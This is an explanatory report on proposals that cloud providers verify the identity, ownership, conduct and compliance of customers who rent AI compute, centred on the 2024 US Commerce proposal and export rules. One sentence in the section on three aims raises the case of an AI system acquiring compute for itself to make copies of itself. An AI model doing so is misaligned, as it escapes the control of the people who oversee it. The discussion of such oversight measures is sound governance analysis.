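# Customer checks as a condition of renting cloud compute

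## What cloud providers know about their customers, and why some want them to know more

Most organizations that train or run AI systems rent their compute, the processing power of AI chips, and pay by time or by number of chips. They rent it from cloud providers, companies that rent out computing infrastructure over the internet. US rules call this service infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A know-your-customer (KYC) check examines who a customer is and what risk it poses. Many countries require banks to make such checks to hinder money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Since 2021, US officials, AI researchers and at least one large cloud company have proposed similar checks on cloud customers, and some of the proposals would have providers refuse customers who fail.

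How much such a duty would change depends on what providers already know about their customers. That varies a lot with the provider's place in the supply chain between the chip designer and the chip's end user.

### How rented compute reaches a customer

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone rents time on it. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them, but others go to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or to a few large distributors that supply many smaller dealers, as Avellar and Grunewald describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Exporters typically collect the buyer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, mainly to check that the buyer is not a front for someone on a restricted list. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),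 which runs export controls, also expects them to look into red flags, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. These checks concern the buyer of the hardware, so if the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter may never learn who uses them.

The chips then go into a data center, where one company may own the building, another guard it, another own the chips and yet another use the compute. BIS recognized this arrangement in a January 2025 rule, since rescinded, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips on a very large scale, first grew in space leased from the data-center companies CyrusOne and Switch (Uptime Institute, 2025). Such a landlord knows its tenant and presumably how much electricity the tenant draws, but it has no dealings with the tenant's customers.

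Dogan's *Top 70+ Cloud GPU Providers*, a commercial comparison updated in September 2026, sorts the firms that rent out GPUs (the chips that run most AI work) into three tiers. Hyperscalers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offer GPUs as one product among many. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialize in GPUs. Marketplaces list machines that belong to many small operators. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together held about two-thirds of the worldwide infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) market, then roughly $180 billion, when Allison and Triolo wrote *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024).

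Smaller providers matter to any scheme that needs every provider to take part. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds. Synergy Research figures in Channel Insider's *AI Demand Pushes Neoclouds into the Channel Conversation* put neocloud revenue at $9 billion in 2024 and $25 billion in 2025.

Of all the companies in the chain, the cloud provider can best see how much compute a customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews the data that providers hold. Because providers bill for chips by the hour, they know how many chips an account used and for how long. They can also get basic technical readings of how the hardware is working. From this data, a provider could probably distinguish training a large model from inference, which is running a finished one. It could also estimate the total number of arithmetic operations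 (FLOP). But it cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

Even this information covers only the account holder. A reseller rents compute from a cloud provider and rents it on to its own customers, so the provider sees a single account in the reseller's name. The reseller may know who is using the compute, but foreign resellers "might not track identity", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In that case, investigators who serve a legal order on the US provider do not get a name. Sales through intermediaries are also spreading to the neoclouds, several of which have used partner programs to attract them, according to CRN's *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*. Marketplaces can also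 hide a machine's owner from the customer. Customers of Vast.ai generally learn which country a machine is in but not who owns it, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* ratings.

Some companies run their AI work on their own chips, so they have no customer to check. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, since a large technology company could otherwise avoid those duties by labeling its usage as internal.

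### What providers ask for at sign-up

In September 2021, the Commerce Department asked the industry how providers verified customers' identities, and received 21 comments. Commenters said that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally require an email address and a payment method. Those comments are now five years old, but the providers' current instructions do not look very different.

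AWS asks a new customer for an email address, contact details, a valid payment method and a phone number, and sends a code to the phone. It lists this last step under identity verification, though the code only shows that somebody has the phone. Google Cloud is stricter about payment. The name and billing address must match the card issuer's records, prepaid and virtual cards may not work, and customers have to switch off any VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. Alibaba Cloud, in instructions updated in April 2026, asks for an email address, a phone number and a credit card or PayPal account. A passport, driver's license or business certificate is optional for most of its users.

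DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* page, last verified in March 2026, says the company verifies identity through payment information to keep out spammers and bots. In effect, the provider relies on a check that the customer's bank has already made. This costs little and probably stops careless fraudsters. It does much less against a thief who has the full details of a stolen card, and it doesn't show who owns a company that pays with a corporate card.

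Some small GPU providers accept payments that don't go through a bank. Runpod's *Billing overview* lists cards, cryptocurrency and, above $5,000, invoices as payment methods. Customers who pay in cryptocurrency must first complete any KYC verification required for it. Runpod also caps spending at $80 an hour by default and raises the cap automatically as an account builds a history. The marketplace CLORE.AI asks customers for less information. Its *FAQ* describes signing up with an email address and a password, and lists only cryptocurrencies as payment methods.

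These are self-service procedures. A customer who wants ten thousand chips would presumably negotiate a contract and tell the provider a good deal in the process. Runpod already asks anyone who needs a higher limit immediately to explain the use case. Providers check customers to get paid and to keep abuse off their machines, so they tend to know more about customers who spend more. They know little about small accounts, and possibly little about large users who rent through a reseller.

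Until recently, US law did little to change this. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI compute.

### Where the idea came from

The first push for customer checks followed the SolarWinds hack, revealed in 2020, in which operators linked to Russia entered US government networks, in part through Microsoft's managed cloud services. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Allison and Triolo recount that industry objected and the work stalled early in the Biden administration. Interest in AI revived it in 2023. Microsoft's Brad Smith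 called for KYC-style techniques in AI development, a House bill of July proposed to prohibit support for the cloud use of export-controlled chips by actors in China or Macau, and Egan and Heim proposed a KYC scheme for large users of AI compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 then called for providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to ensure that their foreign resellers verify identities. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on returning to office in January 2025, but left his 2021 order in force.

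### Three aims that need different checks

Allison and Triolo see three problems behind the US effort: hacking campaigns that run on American cloud servers, Chinese companies that get around chip export controls, and wider safety and security risks from a new generation of AI systems. These problems may require different customer checks.

The Commerce Department was worried about foreign attackers who rent US servers, use them to steal data or probe critical infrastructure, and then quickly move to replacement servers. Because registration is quick and temporary, investigators lose track of them. Such attacks need no AI chips and little compute, so almost any account could be used for one. An identity check might slow attackers down, and it gives investigators a name to start from afterwards. Some respondents to the department's 2021 notice doubted that checks would achieve even this, arguing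 that malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity verification.

From October 2022, US export controls prohibited Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips elsewhere. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centers built to supply compute to China, and probably to some smuggling.

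A customer of this sort may be a real company using its real name, so the provider needs to know where its ultimate parent has its headquarters and who ultimately owns or controls it (its beneficial owner). The number of chips rented also matters. Egan and Heim argued that a small number of advanced chips would give China no advantage over what it already has, and that a provider can shut off rented access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. They gave this as a reason to prefer monitoring and targeted limits to a blanket ban. The US has since brought such rentals under export control, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, missing customer records at a foreign data center are a reason not to supply it with AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

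The remaining aim is to let governments see who is training the most capable models, which involves few customers. Heim and colleagues are concerned with workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Many of the companies that can afford them are household names, so checking their identity would add nothing. Governments lack information about whether a particular training run is under way, how large it is and what precautions are in place. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty applies. Executive Order 14110 applied its cloud reporting duty only to training by foreign customers, whereas Heim and colleagues would extend record keeping to US customers, arguing that safety risks can also arise at home.

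Identity could still matter at this level in the unusual case of an AI system trying to acquire compute for itself, for instance to make copies of itself. Egan and Heim mention this possibility and want checks that the customer is a legitimate legal entity.

| Aim | Customers who matter | What the provider has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop attacks from rented servers | Potentially any account, however small | Whether a real, traceable person is behind the account, and whether it shows signs of abuse |
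| Keep barred companies from renting chips | Companies that rent AI chips in quantity, directly or through a reseller | Who ultimately owns the customer, where its parent has its headquarters, and how much capacity it gets |
| Show governments who trains the most capable models | A small number of developers, domestic ones included | How much compute a training run uses, and what the customer is training |

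A rule that fits one row of the table can miss the others almost completely. If providers checked only customers above a threshold set for giant training runs, they would not check a hacker with a $10 account. If they required a passport from every account holder, they would inconvenience many students and small firms, and a Singapore company with a genuine local director and a parent in Shenzhen could still pass.

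### Identity, conduct and compliance

The requirements a provider could place on a customer can also be separated, and one of them is proof of identity. Executive Order 13984 approached this through a customer identification program, a provider's written procedure for collecting, verifying and keeping customers' identity details. Proof of identity has the longest precedent, which comes from banking, but alone it excludes hardly anyone. It makes a customer traceable and supplies a name to compare with sanctions and export-control lists.

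A different requirement is a clean record of conduct on the customer's current and earlier accounts. The 2021 order includes a version of this, authorizing the Commerce Secretary to prohibit or restrict accounts for foreign persons with a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, and even for people in a foreign jurisdiction where many such users are found. Providers already apply a much narrower version for commercial reasons. Google Cloud makes customers clear unpaid balances before they open a new billing account, and Runpod gives accounts a more generous spending cap based on their history. Such a record is hard to use on newcomers, because honest first-time customers and attackers who have just opened an account both lack one.

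Providers could also require a compliance record, meaning an audit report, license, certificate or other evidence that the customer has met its legal or safety duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud providers confirm compliance with safety regulations when a customer's use exceeds a set threshold, and deny compute above that threshold to unverified users. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that providers could refuse service to unlicensed firms. Heim and colleagues extend this to refusing to deploy an unlicensed model. All of these proposals depend on some authority having issued a license or defined an audit. Otherwise, the provider would have to judge the customer's safety practices itself, and it cannot see the customer's code. Compliance is therefore the condition furthest from what providers do at sign-up today.

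A customer can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. A well-known Chinese AI company might prove its identity and have a spotless record as a tenant, but export rules could still bar it from renting at scale. A famous US laboratory might satisfy any provider about its identity and conduct, yet lack a safety audit that some future law requires. However, a provider must verify a customer's identity before it can assess compliance or conduct, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the customer earned the license or good record it presents.

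## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

An identity check compares what a customer claims with evidence that the customer could not easily have made up. The evidence is usually a government document or a third party's records for a person, and an entry in an official register for a company. The provider also needs to find out who owns the company, which is much harder.

### How a check works

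When someone opens an account from home, the provider first collects a name, an address and any other details it plans to verify. The applicant may then photograph a passport or driver's license. Software checks the layout, the expiry date and whether the printed details match the machine-readable lines. Many passports also contain a chip that a phone can read, and the chip's digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the data since the state issued the passport.

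An applicant can present a genuine passport that belongs to someone else. The applicant therefore takes a selfie, and software compares it with the passport photo. A liveness test checks for signs that the camera recorded a live face rather than a printed picture or a synthetic video.

A provider can also skip documents and compare the applicant's name, address and phone number with the records of a credit bureau or phone company. This is quicker, but many people with little credit history fail the check, and a thief with someone's full details may pass. Whichever method it uses, the provider then accepts the applicant, rejects them or refers the case to staff. It records the evidence and the result, and decides when to check again, such as when a document expires or the payment method changes.

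An identity check can wrongly accept an impostor or reject a genuine applicant. Face-matching software produces a similarity score, and the provider chooses how high the score must be to pass. A stricter cutoff stops more impostors but turns away more genuine applicants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-matching software, therefore reports how often a product fails to match two photos of the same person at a fixed rate of false matches. A provider can't assume the same error rate for its whole check, because if a forged license carries the impostor's own photo and the document step misses the forgery, the faces will match.

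Suppose, to take invented figures, that a check wrongly rejects 2% of genuine applicants and wrongly accepts 5% of impostors. If 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are impostors, the check would reject about 2,000 genuine applicants and 95 impostors, so roughly 95% of the people it rejected would be genuine. A failed check is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and the provider needs another way for genuine applicants to prove who they are. An impostor's chance of getting through also rises above 5% if they can keep trying, reaching about 50% after 14 independent attempts.

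If the customer is a company, the provider collects its registered name, number and address, and looks it up in the register of the country where it is incorporated to confirm that it exists and is still active. The provider then has to check the identity of the person opening the account and confirm that they may act for the company, for example because the register lists them as a director. It asks who owns the company and compares all the names with sanctions and export-control lists. It should check again when the owners change, although it will often depend on the customer to report the change.

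### The US proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal of 29 January 2024 sets out these steps for cloud providers in unusual detail. Each US provider would write its own customer identification program to suit its size, products and risks, but every program would have to meet a common minimum. The proposal covers US resellers and free trials, but not the foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

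Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to obtain:

- the person's full legal name, or every name under which a company has done business
- a home or business address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address
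- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses that the customer uses to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access.

The provider could collect most of that last item only after the account opened, because it is essentially a log of when and from where the customer connects. Commerce left out passport and other national identification numbers because it judged, after public comment, that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

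Commerce believed that many providers already collected this information. That is plausible for payment and contact details, which the large providers ask for at sign-up. It is less plausible that they collected the names of a company's owners or verified customers' identities. The provider would have to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, using documents, other methods or both. It could choose which documents to accept, but would have to explain how it determines that they are valid. Commerce set no maximum error rate, though it asked whether a reference to NIST's digital identity guidelines would help.

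Commerce and industry disagreed about which services the rule should cover. Commerce wanted a broad definition because attackers can use many kinds of online service, and it included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to users. The definition requires that customers can run their own software, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, objected that these networks don't allow this. The coalition feared that a broad reading would also cover blog hosts and photo storage. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, but the coalition thought a census category of over 17,000 companies was a better fit. AI chip rental plainly falls within the definition, so a narrower rule for AI compute could avoid most of this dispute.

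### Deciding who is foreign

Providers would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A US person is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under US law, or anyone located in the United States, and everyone else is foreign. A Canadian tourist in Chicago would count as a US person while she was there. A Delaware company with a majority owner in Moscow would also be a US person, but the provider would still have to identify and verify the owner.

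To treat an account as American, the provider would have to determine that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. It would also have to use reasonable due diligence to ascertain the identity of anyone who claims to be one. Yet Commerce says in its explanation of the rule that providers need not verify the identity of US customers. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a foreign attacker can falsely claim to be a US person.

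The coalition argued that a provider would have to verify everyone to be confident that any one customer was not foreign. It complained that Commerce did not specify what information would suffice, even for a service with very little computing power, and gave no assurance that a provider could rely on a customer's own answer. With potential civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, providers would tend to ask for too much information. Commerce itself asked commenters whether its list of data would let providers tell foreign customers from others. The coalition seems right, because a rule that applies only to foreigners still requires some check on everybody. Whoever writes the rule needs to decide how thorough that first check should be.

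In the US Chamber of Commerce's comments, Voci (2024) argued that identity checks depend on malicious actors being truthful about their identity, nationality and location. This is somewhat overstated, since document checks are meant to test such claims. His point about stolen credentials is stronger, because an attacker who takes over a verified American customer's account will look like a US person to the provider.

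Voci proposed limiting the duty to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting customers from allied countries and close trading partners. This would reduce the number of full checks and perhaps some of the friction with Europe over personal data. But the provider would still have to establish which country a customer comes from, and a hacker willing to pose as an American would presumably also pose as someone from an exempt country, such as the Netherlands.

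### Failed checks and records

Each program would have to set out what happens when the provider can't form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. The provider would define when it refuses to open an account, when it closes one after attempts to verify the customer have failed, and on what terms a customer may use one while checks continue, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Even brief access could be enough for an attack, and Commerce invited comments on whether to allow any access before verification succeeds.

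The proposal would also require a provider to have a procedure for helping honest customers who fail the check and people whose details somebody else has used to open an account. Commerce set no deadline for this help and left its form to the provider.

The provider would keep the identifying details, a copy or description of any document it relied on, a description of its other methods and their results, and a record of how it resolved any substantial discrepancy. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce chose this period so that law enforcement could still obtain the records if it later suspected the account. The provider would have to restrict access to staff who need the records, and protect the records with encryption or other means.

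Commerce proposed that customers would have to report new beneficial owners and that the provider would periodically verify that its information was still accurate. The interval between these re-checks would depend on risk and would not be fixed. A company that sells a controlling stake and doesn't report it could therefore keep its old result for some time.

### What resellers would have to do

US resellers would count as providers and run their own programs, although they could agree to adopt the program of the company whose compute they resell. Commerce has less authority over foreign resellers, so it would make US providers responsible for them. A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that kept a written program meeting the same requirements for identity checks, records and re-checks. The provider would have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten calendar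 days of a request.

If the provider received evidence that a foreign reseller was not running its program, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. This gives the provider a strong reason to check the reseller's paperwork, but perhaps also a reason not to look much further, since evidence of failure could lose it a large customer. Commerce defines knowledge to include willful avoidance of facts, which would reduce that temptation a little.

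The coalition objected that resellers often hold the final customer's contact and payment details, and that the company supplying the servers has no reason to collect them. Resellers guard their customer lists because a supplier who had the list could approach the customers directly. On at least one reading, the draft rule is milder than this objection implies, because it defines a customer as whoever contracts with the provider, here the reseller. The provider would collect a description of the reseller's program and figures on unverified accounts, but not necessarily every user's name. This protects the reseller's business, but investigators would still depend on the reseller for names.

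It is also unclear who counts as a reseller. The coalition gave the example of a company that rents servers, builds an application on them and sells access to it. It wanted Commerce to exclude such companies if their users cannot run their own software.

### Certification and exemptions

Each provider would certify its own program and those of its foreign resellers to Commerce every year. It would describe its verification tools, list its foreign resellers and give the number of accounts held by foreign customers whose identity it had not verified. For these accounts, it would explain how it was trying to verify the customer, when it would cut off access if verification failed, and how it would stop the same person from opening another account. It would also have to track every failed verification and record the outcome. Commerce could conduct its own assessments and request an audit.

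Commerce could use these figures to see where customers were getting stuck, but not how many impostors had passed, because a provider that accepts a good forgery records it as a success. Someone would have to test the system with false identities or trace accounts back after an attack to estimate the number of impostors.

A provider could get an exemption from the identity program by showing that it had a good program for detecting and responding to abuse. Commerce would consider how well the provider spotted and handled red flags, and whether it oversaw its resellers, took part in joint work on detecting abuse, and cooperated voluntarily with investigators. Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time. The exemption would not cover reports on AI training.

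The Chamber supported this alternative in principle, because it thought money would do more good spent on detecting abuse than on identity checks. It wanted a clear timetable for decisions, a right of appeal and at least two years after a decision to build an identity program. The coalition doubted that many providers would apply. It thought the alternative could be more burdensome than the identity checks, and noted that providers would have to consider suspicious identity evidence as a red flag, which assumes that they collect identity evidence.

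### The proposal's status and the lost AI-training reports

Nearly three years later, the rule still appears to be a proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, but relies on a copy from March 2025. The legal basis for the identity checks remains, because a presidential notice of March 2026 in the Federal Register continued the national emergency underlying Executive Order 13984 of 2021 for another year.

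The AI-training reports have a different legal status because they were based on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. Under the proposal, a US provider would have reported to Commerce within 15 calendar days of learning that a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have identified the customer and listed the estimated number of arithmetic operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected the trained model from theft and any relevant breaches in the previous four years. Commerce had left the technical definition of such a model for later.

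The revocation removed the instruction to create these reports, the authority Commerce had cited for them, and the direct mandate for identity checks by foreign resellers. Commerce might still be able to base some reseller duties on the 2021 order, which mentions sub-lessees as well as lessees, but it would have to make a new argument for doing so. The Chamber had asked Commerce in 2024 to implement the two orders in separate rules. Had Commerce done so, it could have finished the identity rule without first separating it from the AI reports.

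Some objections to the reports would remain even under a new order. Voci questioned how the reports could comply with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when providers may disclose customer records without legal process or the customer's consent. He also objected that providers have no direct access to information about a customer's training methods or security practices. A provider could ask the customer, but it would have no way to check the answers it passed on.

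### Why ownership is harder to check than identity

A passport is good evidence of identity because a state has already linked a name to a face. Company ownership is harder to check because it can run through several other companies in different countries, and no single document describes the whole chain. Ownership can also change within hours while the customer's name, address and directors stay the same. A person may control a company through a loan, a voting agreement or a friend who holds shares on their behalf, and the share register will not show that control.

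The 2024 proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer's ownership interests, or who exercises substantial control over the customer. Five partners with 20 percent each would all fail the first test. The second test covers people who have control without a large shareholding, but Commerce had to ask commenters how to define "substantial control". The coalition complained that even an American company would have to produce non-public ownership information before a provider could be sure the company had no foreign owner.

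Company registers confirm that a company exists and often name its directors, but only some list shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the provider has to search again in that company's home country. US companies register with a state, and Delaware, for example, does not require a company to name its owners when it incorporates.

Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, the US created a federal ownership register to fill this gap. In March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network exempted companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there must now report, and they need not report owners who are US persons. The change had little direct effect on cloud providers, because access to the register was reserved mainly for authorities and for financial institutions checking their customers. But it removed a possible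 way for investigators to check what an American shell company had told its provider.

European Union countries also have registers of beneficial owners. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, the rule that gave the general public access to them. A 2024 EU directive gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Banks can use the registers to check their customers. Renting out compute doesn't give a cloud provider the same right, so it may have to justify a request for access or ask the customer for an extract.

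The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for an organization, is a better tool for tracing parent companies. Anyone can look up the record behind it for free. The record gives the organization's official name and address and, if the organization has reported them, its direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that include it in their consolidated accounts. The record does not name the people who ultimately own or control the organization. Many companies have no identifier, and those that do can give a reason instead of reporting their parents.

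Whether such a record is enough depends on the rule. The 2024 proposal concerns individuals, so a parent company's name would not complete the check. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the parent's name and address may be enough. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as looking through the direct customer.

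### An example with two holding companies and a reseller

Suppose Larkfield Analytics, a fictional firm in Singapore, wants to rent a large number of AI chips. It goes to Straits Compute, a fictional Malaysian reseller, which rents chips from a US provider's data center in Malaysia. The ownership chain above Larkfield is as follows.

| Company or person | Where it is based | What it owns |
|---|---|---|
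| Ms. Lin, founder | Shenzhen | 40% of Yunqiao Machines |
| Yunqiao Machines | Shenzhen | 100% of Corrie Investments |
| Corrie Investments, a holding company | British Virgin Islands | 60% of Halden Holdings |
| Halden Holdings, a holding company | Luxembourg | 100% of Larkfield Analytics |

The US provider checks Straits Compute, which is a real company with two Malaysian owners and supplies a well-written customer identification program. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider could probably stop checking there, without hearing of Larkfield.

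Straits then checks Larkfield. The company is listed as active in the Singapore register, its director has a genuine passport, and his face matches the photo. Payment comes from a Singapore bank account in Larkfield's name. All of this information is true. The register also lists Halden as the sole shareholder, so Straits asks who owns Halden.

The director replies that no individual owns 25 percent of Larkfield. Multiplying the shares along the chain supports this, since 40% × 100% × 60% × 100% gives Ms. Lin 24 percent. But if Yunqiao's majority stake in Halden is treated as control of all of Larkfield, her 40 percent of Yunqiao would count as 40 percent of Larkfield. The proposed definition does not specify which calculation to use. She might also count as exercising substantial control, but Straits would need to know how Yunqiao makes decisions. A cautious reseller would record her as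 an owner, while a less cautious one would record no owner and open the account.

The November 2026 rule makes Ms. Lin's percentage much less important. Yunqiao, the ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, so supplying Larkfield with more than the permitted amount of compute would require a license. National Law Review reports that BIS expects records of whether a data center's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons connected with the restricted countries. Both Straits and the US provider therefore have reason to trace the whole chain of ownership and control.

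This may be difficult if Halden and Corrie do not publish their shareholders. Straits could ask for access to Luxembourg's ownership register, but it would have to justify the request. The entry might not help, since a company that has identified no beneficial owner may list a senior manager instead. If Halden had a legal entity identifier and had reported its ultimate parent, Straits could find Yunqiao in a few minutes. Otherwise, Straits would have to ask Larkfield for both holding companies' share registers and independent confirmation that the registers are current. It would have to treat a refusal as a warning sign. Straits would then have to pass the result to the US provider, although resellers prefer to keep such information to themselves.

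Now suppose that Larkfield really belonged to its Singaporean director, with no holding companies, but had a contract to train a model for Yunqiao. Straits could complete the ownership check and find nothing wrong. The license requirement could still apply, because WilmerHale explains that the rule covers a permissible customer that trains or provides AI models for a company in a restricted country. Straits would also have to ask Larkfield whom the work was for.

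## Judging past conduct and compliance history

Even after Straits, the reseller in the example, has traced Larkfield's owners and learned whom the work is for, it does not know whether another provider closed Larkfield's account last year for attacking other people's servers, or whether Larkfield has ever broken export rules. Straits could ask, but a company with a bad record has reason to hide it, so Straits needs a record that somebody else has kept.

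### Blacklists and official findings

Government blacklists are the easiest records of bad conduct to check. The US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals names people and companies under sanctions, and Americans may do almost no business with them. BIS's Entity List has a narrower effect. Exporters need a license to supply a listed party with items that the export rules cover. According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS lists parties that it suspects of illegal activity or of threatening national security. A separate Military End-User List names parties whose activities support military uses.

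A provider has to know which list a customer is on. An American provider must turn away a company under full Treasury sanctions. An Entity List match is less decisive because export rules have traditionally covered the sale of chips rather than their rental. It is still a good reason to look closely at the customer.

BIS can list a company without a conviction, including for how the company uses AI chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that it might list a foreign company that trains AI models for firms headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, if the training could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

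Court judgments and settled export cases are stronger evidence of what a company did, since the company has had a chance to respond, but they arrive late. In November 2026, National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* mentioned allegations that chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia. A provider asked to serve a company facing such allegations would have to decide long before a court ruled.

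Most people who misuse a rented server have probably never been on a government list. If anyone has a record of them, it is probably a cloud provider.

### A provider's own abuse logs

Providers receive complaints when a rented server sends spam, probes other networks or hosts a fake bank page, and their own monitoring detects some of this abuse. A useful log records which account held the server's address at the time, what the complaint was, how quickly the customer fixed the problem and whether the provider suspended the account. Together with records of unpaid bills and disputed card payments, the log gives a fairly good picture of how an account has been used.

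An account's history of abuse may not reflect the conduct of the person behind it, because attackers often break into an honest customer's server and work from there. Executive Order 13984 recognized this and asked officials to study how many people in the United States are "compromised or unwittingly involved". A provider should therefore record whether the customer carried out the abuse or only failed to secure a server. Resellers are also hard to judge, because one with 10,000 users will attract complaints even if nearly all those users are honest. The provider should look at the rate of complaints and how quickly the reseller responds.

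Abuse logs contain even less information about AI training, because a training run doesn't disturb anyone else's network and so draws no complaints. A clean log is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer is careful.

### Records shared between providers

A customer expelled by one provider can open an account with another the same day, and the second provider will have no record of the customer's past conduct. Payment companies have faced a similar problem. When a bank that processes card payments drops a merchant for fraud or certain other reasons, it must enter the merchant in a Mastercard database called MATCH. Other banks must search the database before they sign up a merchant. Each entry includes the merchant's principal owners and a code for the reason, and lapses after five years. The anti-spam organization Spamhaus has kept a narrower register, which lists spam operations that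 at least three internet providers had expelled.

Cloud providers have no shared register where they can check whether another provider expelled a customer for abuse, or whether the customer broke the rules on compute or passed a safety audit. They exchange technical warnings, such as the internet addresses behind an attack, but these identify machines that the attacker will soon abandon.

The US government has not required cloud providers to share threat information with one another. Executive Order 13984 called only for recommendations on voluntary sharing, including any legal protection providers might need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would leave providers free to exchange threat information but would not require it.

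A provider that wrongly listed a company as abusive in a shared register might face a defamation claim, and large providers that agreed on whom to exclude could breach competition law. Mistakes would also do more harm, because a small firm that wrongly loses one account can go elsewhere, but a shared entry could lead every provider to turn it away. The register would therefore need better evidence than a provider needs for its own log, and a narrow list of reasons for an entry.

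### Commerce's unused power to bar accounts

Executive Order 13984 lets the Commerce Department impose "special measures" on accounts. Under one of these, Commerce could prohibit or set conditions on a particular foreign person's accounts if it found that the person had a pattern of obtaining US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others use for it. A careless reseller could therefore lose its supply because of what its customers did.

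The other measure targets countries. Commerce could prohibit or restrict accounts for foreign persons in a country where "any significant number" of foreign persons obtain US cloud services for malicious activity or offer services used for it.

In a case against a person, Commerce would have to consider how much the services are used for malicious and for legitimate purposes, and whether milder action would be enough. In a case against a country, it would consider how much malicious activity comes from that country, whether attackers have obtained US services there, and how well US investigators can get information from it. Before choosing a measure, it would also have to weigh the cost to US providers and the harm to legitimate business.

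Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce could start an investigation itself or act on a referral from another agency or a provider, so a provider's abuse log could lead to an official case. Commerce would publish its decision and reasons in the Federal Register, and the measure would take effect 30 days later, which would also give an attacker time to move.

Commerce has never used either measure. The order bars it from doing so until 180 days after it issues final rules on identity checks, and those rules are still a proposal. If Commerce issued them on 1 January 2027, it could not use either measure before 30 June.

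The country measure is harder to justify, partly because the order does not specify what number is significant. Suppose 500 of one country's million accounts are malicious, and 100 of another country's 2,000. The first country has more malicious accounts, but they make up only 0.05% of its total, compared with 5% in the second. Even in the second country, a ban would mostly affect honest customers. Some commenters on the plan in 2021 warned that the threat alone would drive foreign customers to non-American providers, and others doubted that the measures would work. The measure against particular persons is at least based on what somebody did, though it does little against an attacker who can switch names.

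### Certificates, audits and licenses

Companies' evidence of good conduct is most often about security. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means an outside body found that a company manages information security according to an international standard. A SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion on a company's controls, either on one date or over a period of months. A report that covers a period is better evidence, because the auditor tests whether the controls worked over that time. Both the certificate and the report cover only the systems within their stated scope, so a certificate for the head office doesn't cover the machines on which the company trains its models.

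This evidence helps a provider that worries about stolen models or hijacked accounts, but it is much less useful for judging what the customer intends to do. A well-run company could have both documents and still train a model for a barred firm.

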